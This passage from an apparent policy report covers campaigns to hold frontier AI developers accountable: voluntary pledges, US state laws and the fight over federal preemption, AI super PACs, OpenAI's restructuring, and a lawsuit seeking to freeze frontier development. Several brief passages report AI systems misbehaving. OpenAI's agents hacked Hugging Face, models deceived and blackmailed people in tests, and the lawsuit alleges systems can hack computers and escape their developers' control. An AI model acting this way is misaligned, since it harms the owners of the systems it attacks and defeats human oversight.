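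The Paris Call goes further than the American accord. Its signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive safety evaluation results in a standard format, keep them in a shared public repository, and report serious incidents. Governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting a model down, even during training or internal use.

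CeSIA said that the Paris Call was too weak. The text sets no shared risk limits, which were the point of the red lines CeSIA had campaigned for. Developers promised to install a way of stopping a model but did not say when they would use it, whereas in Seoul each developer had promised to define for itself when it would stop a model. The text provides for outside evaluation only "where appropriate", which leaves the choice largely to the developer.

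The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, are the vaguest of the three. King Charles had invited industry leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises policy discussions, ran confidential talks afterwards. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the principles hold that AI should serve people and the environment, its benefits should be fairly shared, and humans should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that calls the companies signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names them only as contributors, along with people from government, universities and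 civil society, and says the principles are not meant to prescribe regulation.

| Pledge | Who drafted it | Which companies | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Biden administration, with the companies | Sixteen | Only what companies choose to publish |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | British and South Korean governments, with the companies | Sixteen at first | Whether a framework exists, and what it contains |
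| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and officials | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (xAI) | Whether a company announces an auditor; no duty to publish the audit |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | French hosts, with participants | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others | Whether evaluation results appear |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Participants in talks run by Ditchley | Contributors, with no published list of signatories | Almost nothing |

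Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Joint Commitment and the Paris Call. A developer can choose the pledge that suits it, and a rival that signs nothing avoids the burden of complying.

### Are pledges worth having?

Pledges can be made faster than laws. The Joint Commitment took about a week from Zuckerberg's idea to Trump's signature, whereas the EU's AI Act took more than three years. This speed is a serious advantage in a field that changes every few months. Wang and colleagues add that companies can use pledges to try out different methods and to follow one approach across several countries. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a step towards an industry standard, though one that leaves questions open.

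A pledge can also become law. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote the accord's statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Some American states have already made publishing a safety framework, previously voluntary, a legal duty. A company that has boasted of meeting a requirement finds it hard to call that requirement unworkable. This is how Keck and Sikkink's accountability politics works, and it requires a promise precise enough to quote.

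Most of these promises are vague. "Empowering trust and safety teams", one of the 2023 commitments, could mean almost anything. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. The Associated Press also reported that signatories of the 2026 accord were already doing some of what it required or had promised it before. Five of the six had signed the 2023 White House commitments, which included testing by outsiders. Signing again required little of them, and in return they had lunch with the president.

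The larger worry is that a pledge may take the place of a law. On the day of the signing, Trump promised not to limit AI development and praised the companies' "self-policing". Duball reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, called an earlier congressional task force's legislative ideas obsolete. British tobacco companies used voluntary codes to avoid legislation. No internal papers show AI companies doing the same, and some of their leaders ask for regulation. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued after the signing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

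Trump called the accord "morally binding". American consumer law provides a firmer constraint, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public statement as deception. It could therefore act against a company that lied about having an auditor, but not against one that openly abandoned its pledge. Trump did not include the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

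### Who gets into the room

The summits that produced some of these pledges were hard for most campaigners to get into. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with about 150 people, mainly from governments, companies and universities. More than a hundred organisations, including trade unions and digital-rights groups, signed an open letter calling it a missed opportunity because it left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. Researchers worried about AI causing a catastrophe had much better access, and the agenda largely reflected their concerns.

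The Paris summit of February 2025 was far larger, and France gave more attention to jobs, culture, the environment and developing countries. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that China and India signed its declaration but the United States and Britain did not. The summit was also the deadline for the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. In Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, the governments "note the voluntary commitments" made at the earlier summits. They did not ask which companies had kept those commitments, so the Midas Project and METR took on that work.

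In 2024, a UN advisory body counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that belonged to none of seven leading international initiatives on AI governance. The Paris Call of 2026 hardly changes this, since Sierra Leone is its only African signatory. CIVICUS's survey found that money is also a barrier.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all member states, and companies, researchers and NGOs can contribute. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with a scientific panel of forty experts, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. The 5Rights coalition directed its call for precertification to this meeting, and Russell warned there about models that deceive and blackmail in tests. António Guterres said that this generation may be the last able to set the terms on which people and machines live together.

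The Dialogue gives rights groups, safety researchers and small states the same platform, which no summit had fully done. But it cannot make rules. Its organisers summarise the discussion, and no government or company has to act on the summary. The United States, whose companies build most frontier models, told the UN in September 2025 that it rejected centralised global governance of AI. Campaigners have the support of many governments but few of the most important ones, much like those who want a treaty on autonomous weapons.

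### Pressure from shareholders

Investors can reach companies that ignore NGOs. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on social goals, runs a Collective Impact Coalition on ethical AI in which asset managers and civil society groups jointly press technology companies. They ask each company to publish principles for its use of AI, then to show how it applies them and who is responsible. The investors write letters, meet executives and sometimes support shareholder resolutions.

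By the alliance's counts, about a quarter of 200 large technology companies had published AI principles in 2023, and somewhat more than a third had two years later. The increase is real and outsiders can verify it, but the coalition cannot take all the credit. ChatGPT had put AI on the agenda of company boards, and the EU was writing a law on it. Principles are also the easiest thing to ask for, and a company can delete them, as Google did with its weapons pledge.

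Ownership limits what investors can do at frontier AI companies. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders hold about half the votes at its parent company, so other shareholders cannot outvote them. OpenAI and Anthropic long had only private investors, but Anthropic has now filed to sell shares to the public. According to Duball, its prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, so a safety promise repeated there would carry more weight than one made at a palace or a White House lunch.

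On the five-stage scale, these campaigns have reached "declared position" many times. They reached "changed procedure" where developers published safety frameworks or let outsiders test their models. The promises became an "adopted rule" only where legislators wrote them into law. As for "changed behaviour", OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the September accord, but there is no sign that a pledge made it do so. Four of the leading developers have loosened the commitments that would have required them to stop.

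## US state laws on frontier AI and the fight to block them

Three US states have written part of AI companies' voluntary safety promises into law. California acted first, in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, and New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. The Trump administration and a group of technology investors want to replace these laws with one national rule, and campaigners who rarely work together are cooperating to stop that.

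### Why California's second bill passed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

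The bill's sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth-led group Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, more than a hundred Hollywood figures and Elon Musk also supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Californian Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They argued that the federal government should set such rules, and that a company that publishes its model cannot control what others do with it. In August Wiener dropped a proposed state agency from the bill and limited when the attorney general could sue before harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

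Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, so it could miss a smaller model in a dangerous setting and burden a large one doing harmless work. Any size or cost threshold has that weakness, though this one also spared start-ups. Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their final report in June 2025 emphasised transparency and incident reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that Wiener took the report as approval to put those ideas into a new bill, SB 53.

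Two of the vetoed bill's three sponsors also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, according to a California Legislature analysis. The new bill dropped the shutdown requirement, the annual audit and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Large developers must instead publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, send it summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and protect whistleblowers. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country.

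Several things had changed in that year. Most of the large developers had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so SB 53 mainly required them to keep doing what they had agreed to. The industry was also divided. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and OpenAI and Meta fought much less than in 2024, but Andreessen Horowitz and the main trade associations still objected. Newsom could also present the law as filling a gap, and his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, mentions "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

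SB 53, the lighter bill, makes a company's own promises enforceable. If a developer ignores its published framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But a developer may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The companies that softened their promises to stop work on dangerous models could therefore have done so lawfully under SB 53 by publishing their reasons, whereas SB 1047 would not have left that decision to them.

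### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to replace most of its text with language close to California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

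Illinois restored one of the provisions that California had dropped, a requirement for independent safety audits of frontier models. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require such audits. According to Latham & Watkins, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Developers must report within 24 hours any incident that creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Greenberg Traurig.

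| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Central duty | Withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | As in California | As in California |
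| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
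| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

A $1 million fine is trivial for companies of this size, so the laws matter more for the information they make public and the whistleblowers they protect. They still define a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, and a fixed threshold will miss more models as training becomes more efficient. For that reason, California's law has a state agency review the law's definitions every year.

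The three laws share so much wording that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state template. This weakens the industry's complaint about fifty contradictory rulebooks, at least for frontier models. (The Illinois law also stops the state's own cities and counties from regulating AI, which is what many of its supporters do not want Congress to do to Illinois.)

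### An unlikely alliance against preemption

Preemption occurs when a federal law or order blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz wrote a version for the Senate that tied the freeze to federal broadband money.

The proposal united groups that had little else in common in opposition to it. Child-safety organisations and bereaved parents feared losing new state laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Forty attorneys general, from both parties, would have been unable to bring some cases. Musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law that protects singers' voices from imitation, and unions had won or were seeking state rules on AI at work. AI-safety groups wanted states to remain free to pass bills like Wiener's. Seventeen Republican governors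 also objected, mostly because they thought Washington should not tell states what to do. The safety researchers and rights campaigners who had quarrelled over the 2023 pause letter could oppose the freeze without agreeing on which harms matter most, because it threatened the laws of both groups.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Cruz that shortened the freeze to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. Critics noticed that even the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and Blackburn abandoned the deal. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the outcome was clear by then and even Cruz voted for removal. But the vote did show that few senators wanted to be on record defending the freeze.

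Its backers tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed again. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, asked the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened the states that had them with the loss of some broadband grants. He also asked two federal agencies to consider national standards that would override state rules, and his staff to draft a bill for Congress.

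A president cannot cancel a state law by order, because only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress has given it, can preempt one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has made this argument against every federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order can still deter states that need the money or want to avoid a lawsuit. It singled out Colorado's 2024 law against discriminatory AI for criticism, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats the court fight over Colorado as the test case.

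### What happened when Congress offered something in return

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years but also required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Unions and consumer advocates attacked it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An AI-safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

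The two sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and in July introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats behind it. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, accept independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. It would override fewer state laws than the draft would.

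That was enough to win over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, according to Capitol Releases. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would still preempt state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The alliance held together easily while Congress offered nothing in return for preemption. Once Congress offered federal audits, the alliance's members had to weigh them against the state laws, and they reached different conclusions. Groups that mainly want frontier models audited could reasonably accept the trade, since California and New York do not require audits, but groups that mainly want rules on chatbots, hiring or deepfakes would gain almost nothing from it.

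In early December 2026 the United States still has no federal law on frontier AI, and the state laws stand. Bills that the present Congress does not pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight have become more likely. Because Trump can veto any bill he dislikes, a federal law would probably need to give each side something, and the obvious concession is some preemption of state laws.

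### Election money on both sides

In August 2025, investors who wanted lighter rules tried to change who sits in Congress by starting Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had frightened politicians in 2024 by spending heavily against a few critics. Some months later, a rival network, Public First, formed to support candidates who favour regulation.

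| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, at $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, which gave $20 million to an affiliated non-profit; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million |
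| Money that is hard to trace | More than $30 million routed through new Delaware companies | About $30 million from undisclosed donors to the same non-profit |

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports the Andreessen and Horowitz donations, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports Anthropic's pledge. The Delaware companies appear in an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that routing money this way breaks disclosure rules. The figure for undisclosed money behind Public First is an estimate from an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, so it deserves more caution.

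The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. If the aim was to deter other state legislators, it failed in Illinois, where the governor signed SB 315 within weeks.

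AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races over the whole cycle, by the count Stan cites. The $250 million figure in White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, includes cryptocurrency money. CNBC found during the primaries that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, but many were in safe seats and likely to win anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a few days before the November vote that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Public anger over data centres seems to have made the money unwelcome. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

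In South Carolina, Leading the Future's groups spent between $4 million and $5 million on the Republican Darline Graham, who lost the Senate race to Annie Andrews. In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Public First's side could claim a victory in Colorado, where Manny Rutinel unseated a Republican it had spent $600,000 opposing, but a candidate it had helped through a primary in Alabama lost. Democrats had a strong year, and neither network can show that AI decided a race. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

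Public First shows that campaigners and industry are not always on opposite sides. By late June, groups that favoured regulation had spent nearly $28 million, against $22 million from groups that favoured lighter rules, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic, one of the few companies these laws regulate, is the best-known source of the pro-regulation money. David Sacks, while advising Trump on AI, accused it of using fear to get rules that would hurt smaller rivals. That charge is weak against SB 53 or SB 315, whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue. It is still a problem for campaigners, because Brad Carson, who helps to lead Public First, also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, and readers of the group's criticism of a federal bill should know that. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave the affiliated non-profit some of its money on condition that it not be spent on elections,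 but that money can free other funds for campaigning.

### Subpoenas to the critics

In August 2025, while California's legislators were finishing SB 53, a sheriff's deputy went to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, with a subpoena from OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing to stop it from becoming a more conventional company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting that request. OpenAI sent similar demands to at least six other non-profits, including the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety frameworks.

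Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said several organisations had begun to oppose the restructuring soon after Musk sued, and the company wanted to know who was funding them. Companies in a lawsuit may demand documents from outsiders, and it was fair to ask the Future of Life Institute about its funding because Musk had given it about $10 million in 2015. Encode and the Midas Project said they had taken no money from Musk.

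The explanation fits a request for financial records better than it fits the rest of what OpenAI asked for. According to Calvin, the company also wanted Encode's private communications about SB 53, which had nothing to do with Musk's case. Kwon replied that OpenAI had not opposed the bill. Even Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". For a group with a handful of employees, answering such a demand can take weeks of work and expensive legal advice, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that insurers then turned the organisation away. The critic bears this burden whether or not the company learns anything useful, so even a firm with honest motives can discourage criticism.

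### Charity law and OpenAI's restructuring

Campaigners had more success with OpenAI's legal form than with any bill. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later created a business that the charity controlled. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended that control. Charitable assets must keep serving the purpose donors gave them for, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who used the same power to win OpenAI's promises on teenagers, could object. OpenAI needed their answer soon because the investor SoftBank could cut billions from a promised investment if the change was not complete by the end of 2025.

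Two coalitions wrote to the attorneys general. EyesOnOpenAI, made up of more than fifty mostly Californian charities, foundations and community groups, wanted the state to protect the value of the charity's assets and move them to an independent body. Not For Private Gain, which included former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, was more concerned with control, arguing that the charity had to keep the power to put safety before profit. It asked the officials to block the plan.

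In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the idea of ending the charity's control, and said it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and the two attorneys general's offices. The officials allowed a revised plan on 28 October, on these main conditions:

- The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the business.
- A safety committee under the foundation can stop the release of a model.
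- On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the interests of shareholders.
- The company must give the attorneys general notice of major changes, and it promised to stay in California.

The foundation received a stake of about a quarter of the business, worth about $130 billion at the time. The coalitions did not stop the restructuring, but they and the officials changed its most important feature. The boomerang pattern worked here, with two attorneys general as the stronger allies.

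Critics, including the consumer group Public Citizen, doubt that the foundation will ever overrule the business, because most of the same people sit on both boards. Outsiders cannot test this until the two disagree. The method is also hard to repeat, because Google and Meta were never charities and OpenAI has already made the change that required permission. The officials' remaining power is to enforce the conditions.

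### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits asked a San Francisco court to order Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop developing or deploying more advanced models, a step no legislature has seriously considered. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI and Heat Initiative, a child-safety group. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until early 2026. Another of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, helped to organise Not For Private Gain.

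They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek an injunction against unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

1. Building systems that improve themselves.
2. Developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.
3. Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks.
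4. Deploying systems that hack other people's computers.
5. Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The advocacy groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the safety or comfort of a whole community. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems.

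Much of the evidence consists of the defendants' own words. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. It then quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's statement to investors that week that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is accountability politics in court, since a chief executive who warned of disaster to win regulators' trust will find it awkward to tell a judge that the danger is speculative.

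A freeze on all frontier development nevertheless looks unlikely. The plaintiffs first have to show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property. They say they had to divert staff and funds from other work, and the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a case doctors brought against the insurer Aetna. Showing that the conduct was "unlawful" is harder, because a practice usually meets that test under this statute by breaking some other law, and no law forbids building a more capable model. The companies can point out that California's governor vetoed a ban on releasing dangerous models and that the state then chose disclosure. Judges can also decline to use the statute to settle complicated policy questions that belong to legislators or regulators. And the companies may argue, as Character.AI did, that the First Amendment protects what their models produce.

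The claim about hacking is stronger, because California law already prohibits breaking into computers. The plaintiffs would have to persuade the court that a company is responsible when its agent does this without being asked, but a court seems far more likely to order better containment of such systems than to order a stop to their development. The public nuisance claim has a precedent in a 2017 case, in which a California appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it knowing that it was dangerous. But local governments brought that case, and a private group has to show a special injury of its own.

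The suit could influence the companies even without an injunction. If it survives the first motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which did more damage to tobacco companies than most of the verdicts. The suit also adds to pressure from officials. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That request is still pending, but OpenAI told Reuters that it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing. OpenAI's own security incidents could explain the pause equally well. Eight more states sued the company in October. Companies also risk being sued for slowing down. In September, chatbot subscribers sued several developers over an alleged agreement to do so.

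By November 13 no court had ruled on the non-profits' claims. The campaign for state laws has gone furthest of those described here, reaching "adopted rule" in three states, though two of the laws do not take effect until January. The attorneys general's conditions are also an "adopted rule", but they bind only OpenAI. The alliance against preemption has defended those rules but not added to them. There is little public evidence yet of "changed behaviour", since the laws mostly require developers to publish and follow policies they wrote themselves.

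## How far the results can be credited to the coalitions

Most of the changes in the earlier cases have more than one plausible cause. Amazon stopped selling face matching to American police after two years of campaigning and two weeks of protests over the murder of George Floyd. To credit a coalition with a result, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

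The way campaigners work makes it harder to tell how much of a result is due to them. Large organisations tend to take up causes they think they can win, so their record may partly reflect which causes they chose. They push hardest after a scandal, when prosecutors, journalists and other governments are acting too. They also need to show donors and members that their work is effective, which gives them a reason to claim credit.

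Targets also differ from one another. Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2020), in *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, recall an old warning that the states that ratify a treaty may be those that were going to improve anyway. They add that, likewise, a government that behaves worse after criticism may have drawn the criticism because it was already getting worse.

### Ways to test a claim of influence

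Researchers using process tracing reconstruct a single decision from memos, minutes, interviews and dates, and look for evidence that would be unlikely to exist if the campaign had not mattered. Dyno Nobel's landmine pledge is a good candidate for this method, because the explosives maker gave it within days of journalists questioning its government owner. The method works best when researchers can read what decision makers said to each other, as they can with the tobacco files. AI companies' internal papers are mostly closed, so outsiders have to rely on timing and the companies' own explanations.

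Researchers can also compare campaigns that are alike in most respects. The repeat audit of face software did this by comparing the companies named in the first audit with two that were not. But close matches are hard to find. In *Transnational Advocacy Networks*, edited by Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito, Cecília MacDowell Santos examines cases of violence against women that victims, local groups and international lawyers took to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. Very similar networks got quite different results, partly because members of some networks disagreed about the purpose of their case.

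Statistical studies average over many cases and can control for wealth, war and other influences. They need many cases to compare, including some that the campaign did not reach. The WHO tobacco treaty was hard to evaluate because nearly every country joined it. Campaigns aimed at AI developers are even harder to evaluate because there are only about a dozen leading developers, all under pressure at once, so the best statistical estimates come from older campaigns.

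### Does shaming change governments?

The most cited study is Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008), which covers 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. It measures publicity by counting Amnesty International's press releases and reports, articles on human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. It relates each year's publicity to two scores for the following year. One runs from 0 to 8 and covers what Hafner-Burton calls political terror (killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment). The other runs from 0 to 6 and covers political rights such as fair elections.

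Countries that Amnesty criticised more had worse terror scores a year later. The effect was statistically significant but tiny. By these estimates, the country Amnesty criticised most would score about a tenth of a point worse than one it did not criticise. Political rights seemed to improve, but the main estimates were too weak to rule out chance, and a model meant to correct for which countries get criticised gave only a borderline result. Hafner-Burton suggests that a government can hold an election more easily than it can control its police, and that some rulers use violence to cancel out reforms they made under pressure.

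Strezhnev and colleagues reran the analysis using only the years for which both scores existed, and restored several hundred observations that had dropped out because population figures were missing. With Hafner-Burton's controls for the previous three years of terror, neither effect was statistically significant. The terror effect returned only when they controlled for a single year. They distrust that result because Amnesty probably responds to longer trends. They also point out that if there was no improvement, governments cannot have been cancelling one out. Their reanalysis removes most of the evidence that shaming backfires, but it does not show that shaming works.

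Other studies are more favourable. Franklin's *Shame on You* (2008) examined 873 protests and other challenges to seven Latin American governments between 1981 and 1995, and found that governments repressed challenges less after criticism of their human rights record. Several countries in the region were returning to democracy in those years, so the effect of criticism is harder to isolate. Amanda Murdie and three colleagues, writing in Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito's collection, report that publicity has the most effect when human rights groups are also present in the country and when other governments, international bodies or celebrities join in.

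Snyder (2019) calls the support for an agenda based on shaming "at best tenuous". That seems fair if the agenda consists of publishing reports and waiting. Murdie's findings suggest that publicity deserves more credit when it brings in someone who can penalize the target, as Keck and Sikkink's boomerang pattern predicts.

### Does pressure change companies?

There is less evidence on companies, but in one case it is better. In the 1990s campaigners attacked Nike and other brands over conditions in the Indonesian factories that supplied them. American groups also complained that Indonesia was violating workers' rights, and the US government threatened to withdraw Indonesia's tariff privileges. The Indonesian government responded by raising the minimum wage, which doubled in real terms.

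Harrison and Scorse (2004), in *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, found a way to separate the effect of the campaign from that of the minimum wage. The minimum wage applied to every manufacturer, whereas the campaigners concentrated on textiles, clothing and footwear. Harrison and Scorse compared the growth of unskilled wages from 1990 to 1996 in foreign-owned and exporting plants in those three industries with that in similar plants in other industries. This difference-in-difference design assumes that wages in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the campaign.

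| Effect on | Higher minimum wage | Campaigns against brands |
|---|---|---|
| Real unskilled wages | Up about 25 percent | Up a further 10 to 20 percent |
| Unskilled employment | Down by as much as 10 percentage points | No net loss: more plants closed, but the survivors hired |

Together the two raised real wages at targeted plants by as much as half. The result held up when Harrison and Scorse allowed for investment in technology, exchange rates and booms in output. The later published version, Harrison and Scorse's *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, again found large wage gains, but also a fall in profits. The companies probably would not have given up that profit unprompted.

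Nobody could run Harrison and Scorse's study on AI developers today. They had a census of factories, wage records that the campaigners did not produce, and industries the campaigns had not targeted for comparison. An equivalent for AI would need outsiders to run the same test on targeted and untargeted developers, before and after a campaign. The face audits came close, but they covered only five companies.

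### The information paradox

Campaigns can also look less successful than they are. Keck and Sikkink named this the "information paradox". Activists search for abuses and persuade victims to report them, so the number of known cases rises, and critics take the rise as proof that the activists have failed. In a chapter of Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito's book, Sikkink added that standards of conduct also rise. Once the law recognises rape within marriage, for instance, more rapes can appear in the figures even if men's behaviour has not changed.

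Brazil is Sikkink's main example. On a common five-point scale of state repression, where five is worst, the country averaged three in the 1970s and 1980s, when generals mostly ruled, and four as a full democracy from 1990 to 2013. Yet a government inquiry found that the state rarely killed its political opponents after 1979. Researchers base the scores on the yearly reports of Amnesty and the US State Department. The early reports were short and covered mainly political prisoners, but later ones also covered police shootings of criminal suspects and murders by landowners' gunmen. Nobody knows whether those killings became more common, because human rights groups had not counted them earlier.

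This matters for Hafner-Burton's result, because that terror score also comes from State Department reports. Criticism may bring more investigators into a country, and their findings would then raise its terror score the following year even if the violence had not changed. Sikkink has an obvious interest in showing that advocacy works. But the political scientist Christopher Fariss built a statistical model that corrects for rising standards, and it reversed a similar finding by showing that states that ratified the UN Convention against Torture had improved.

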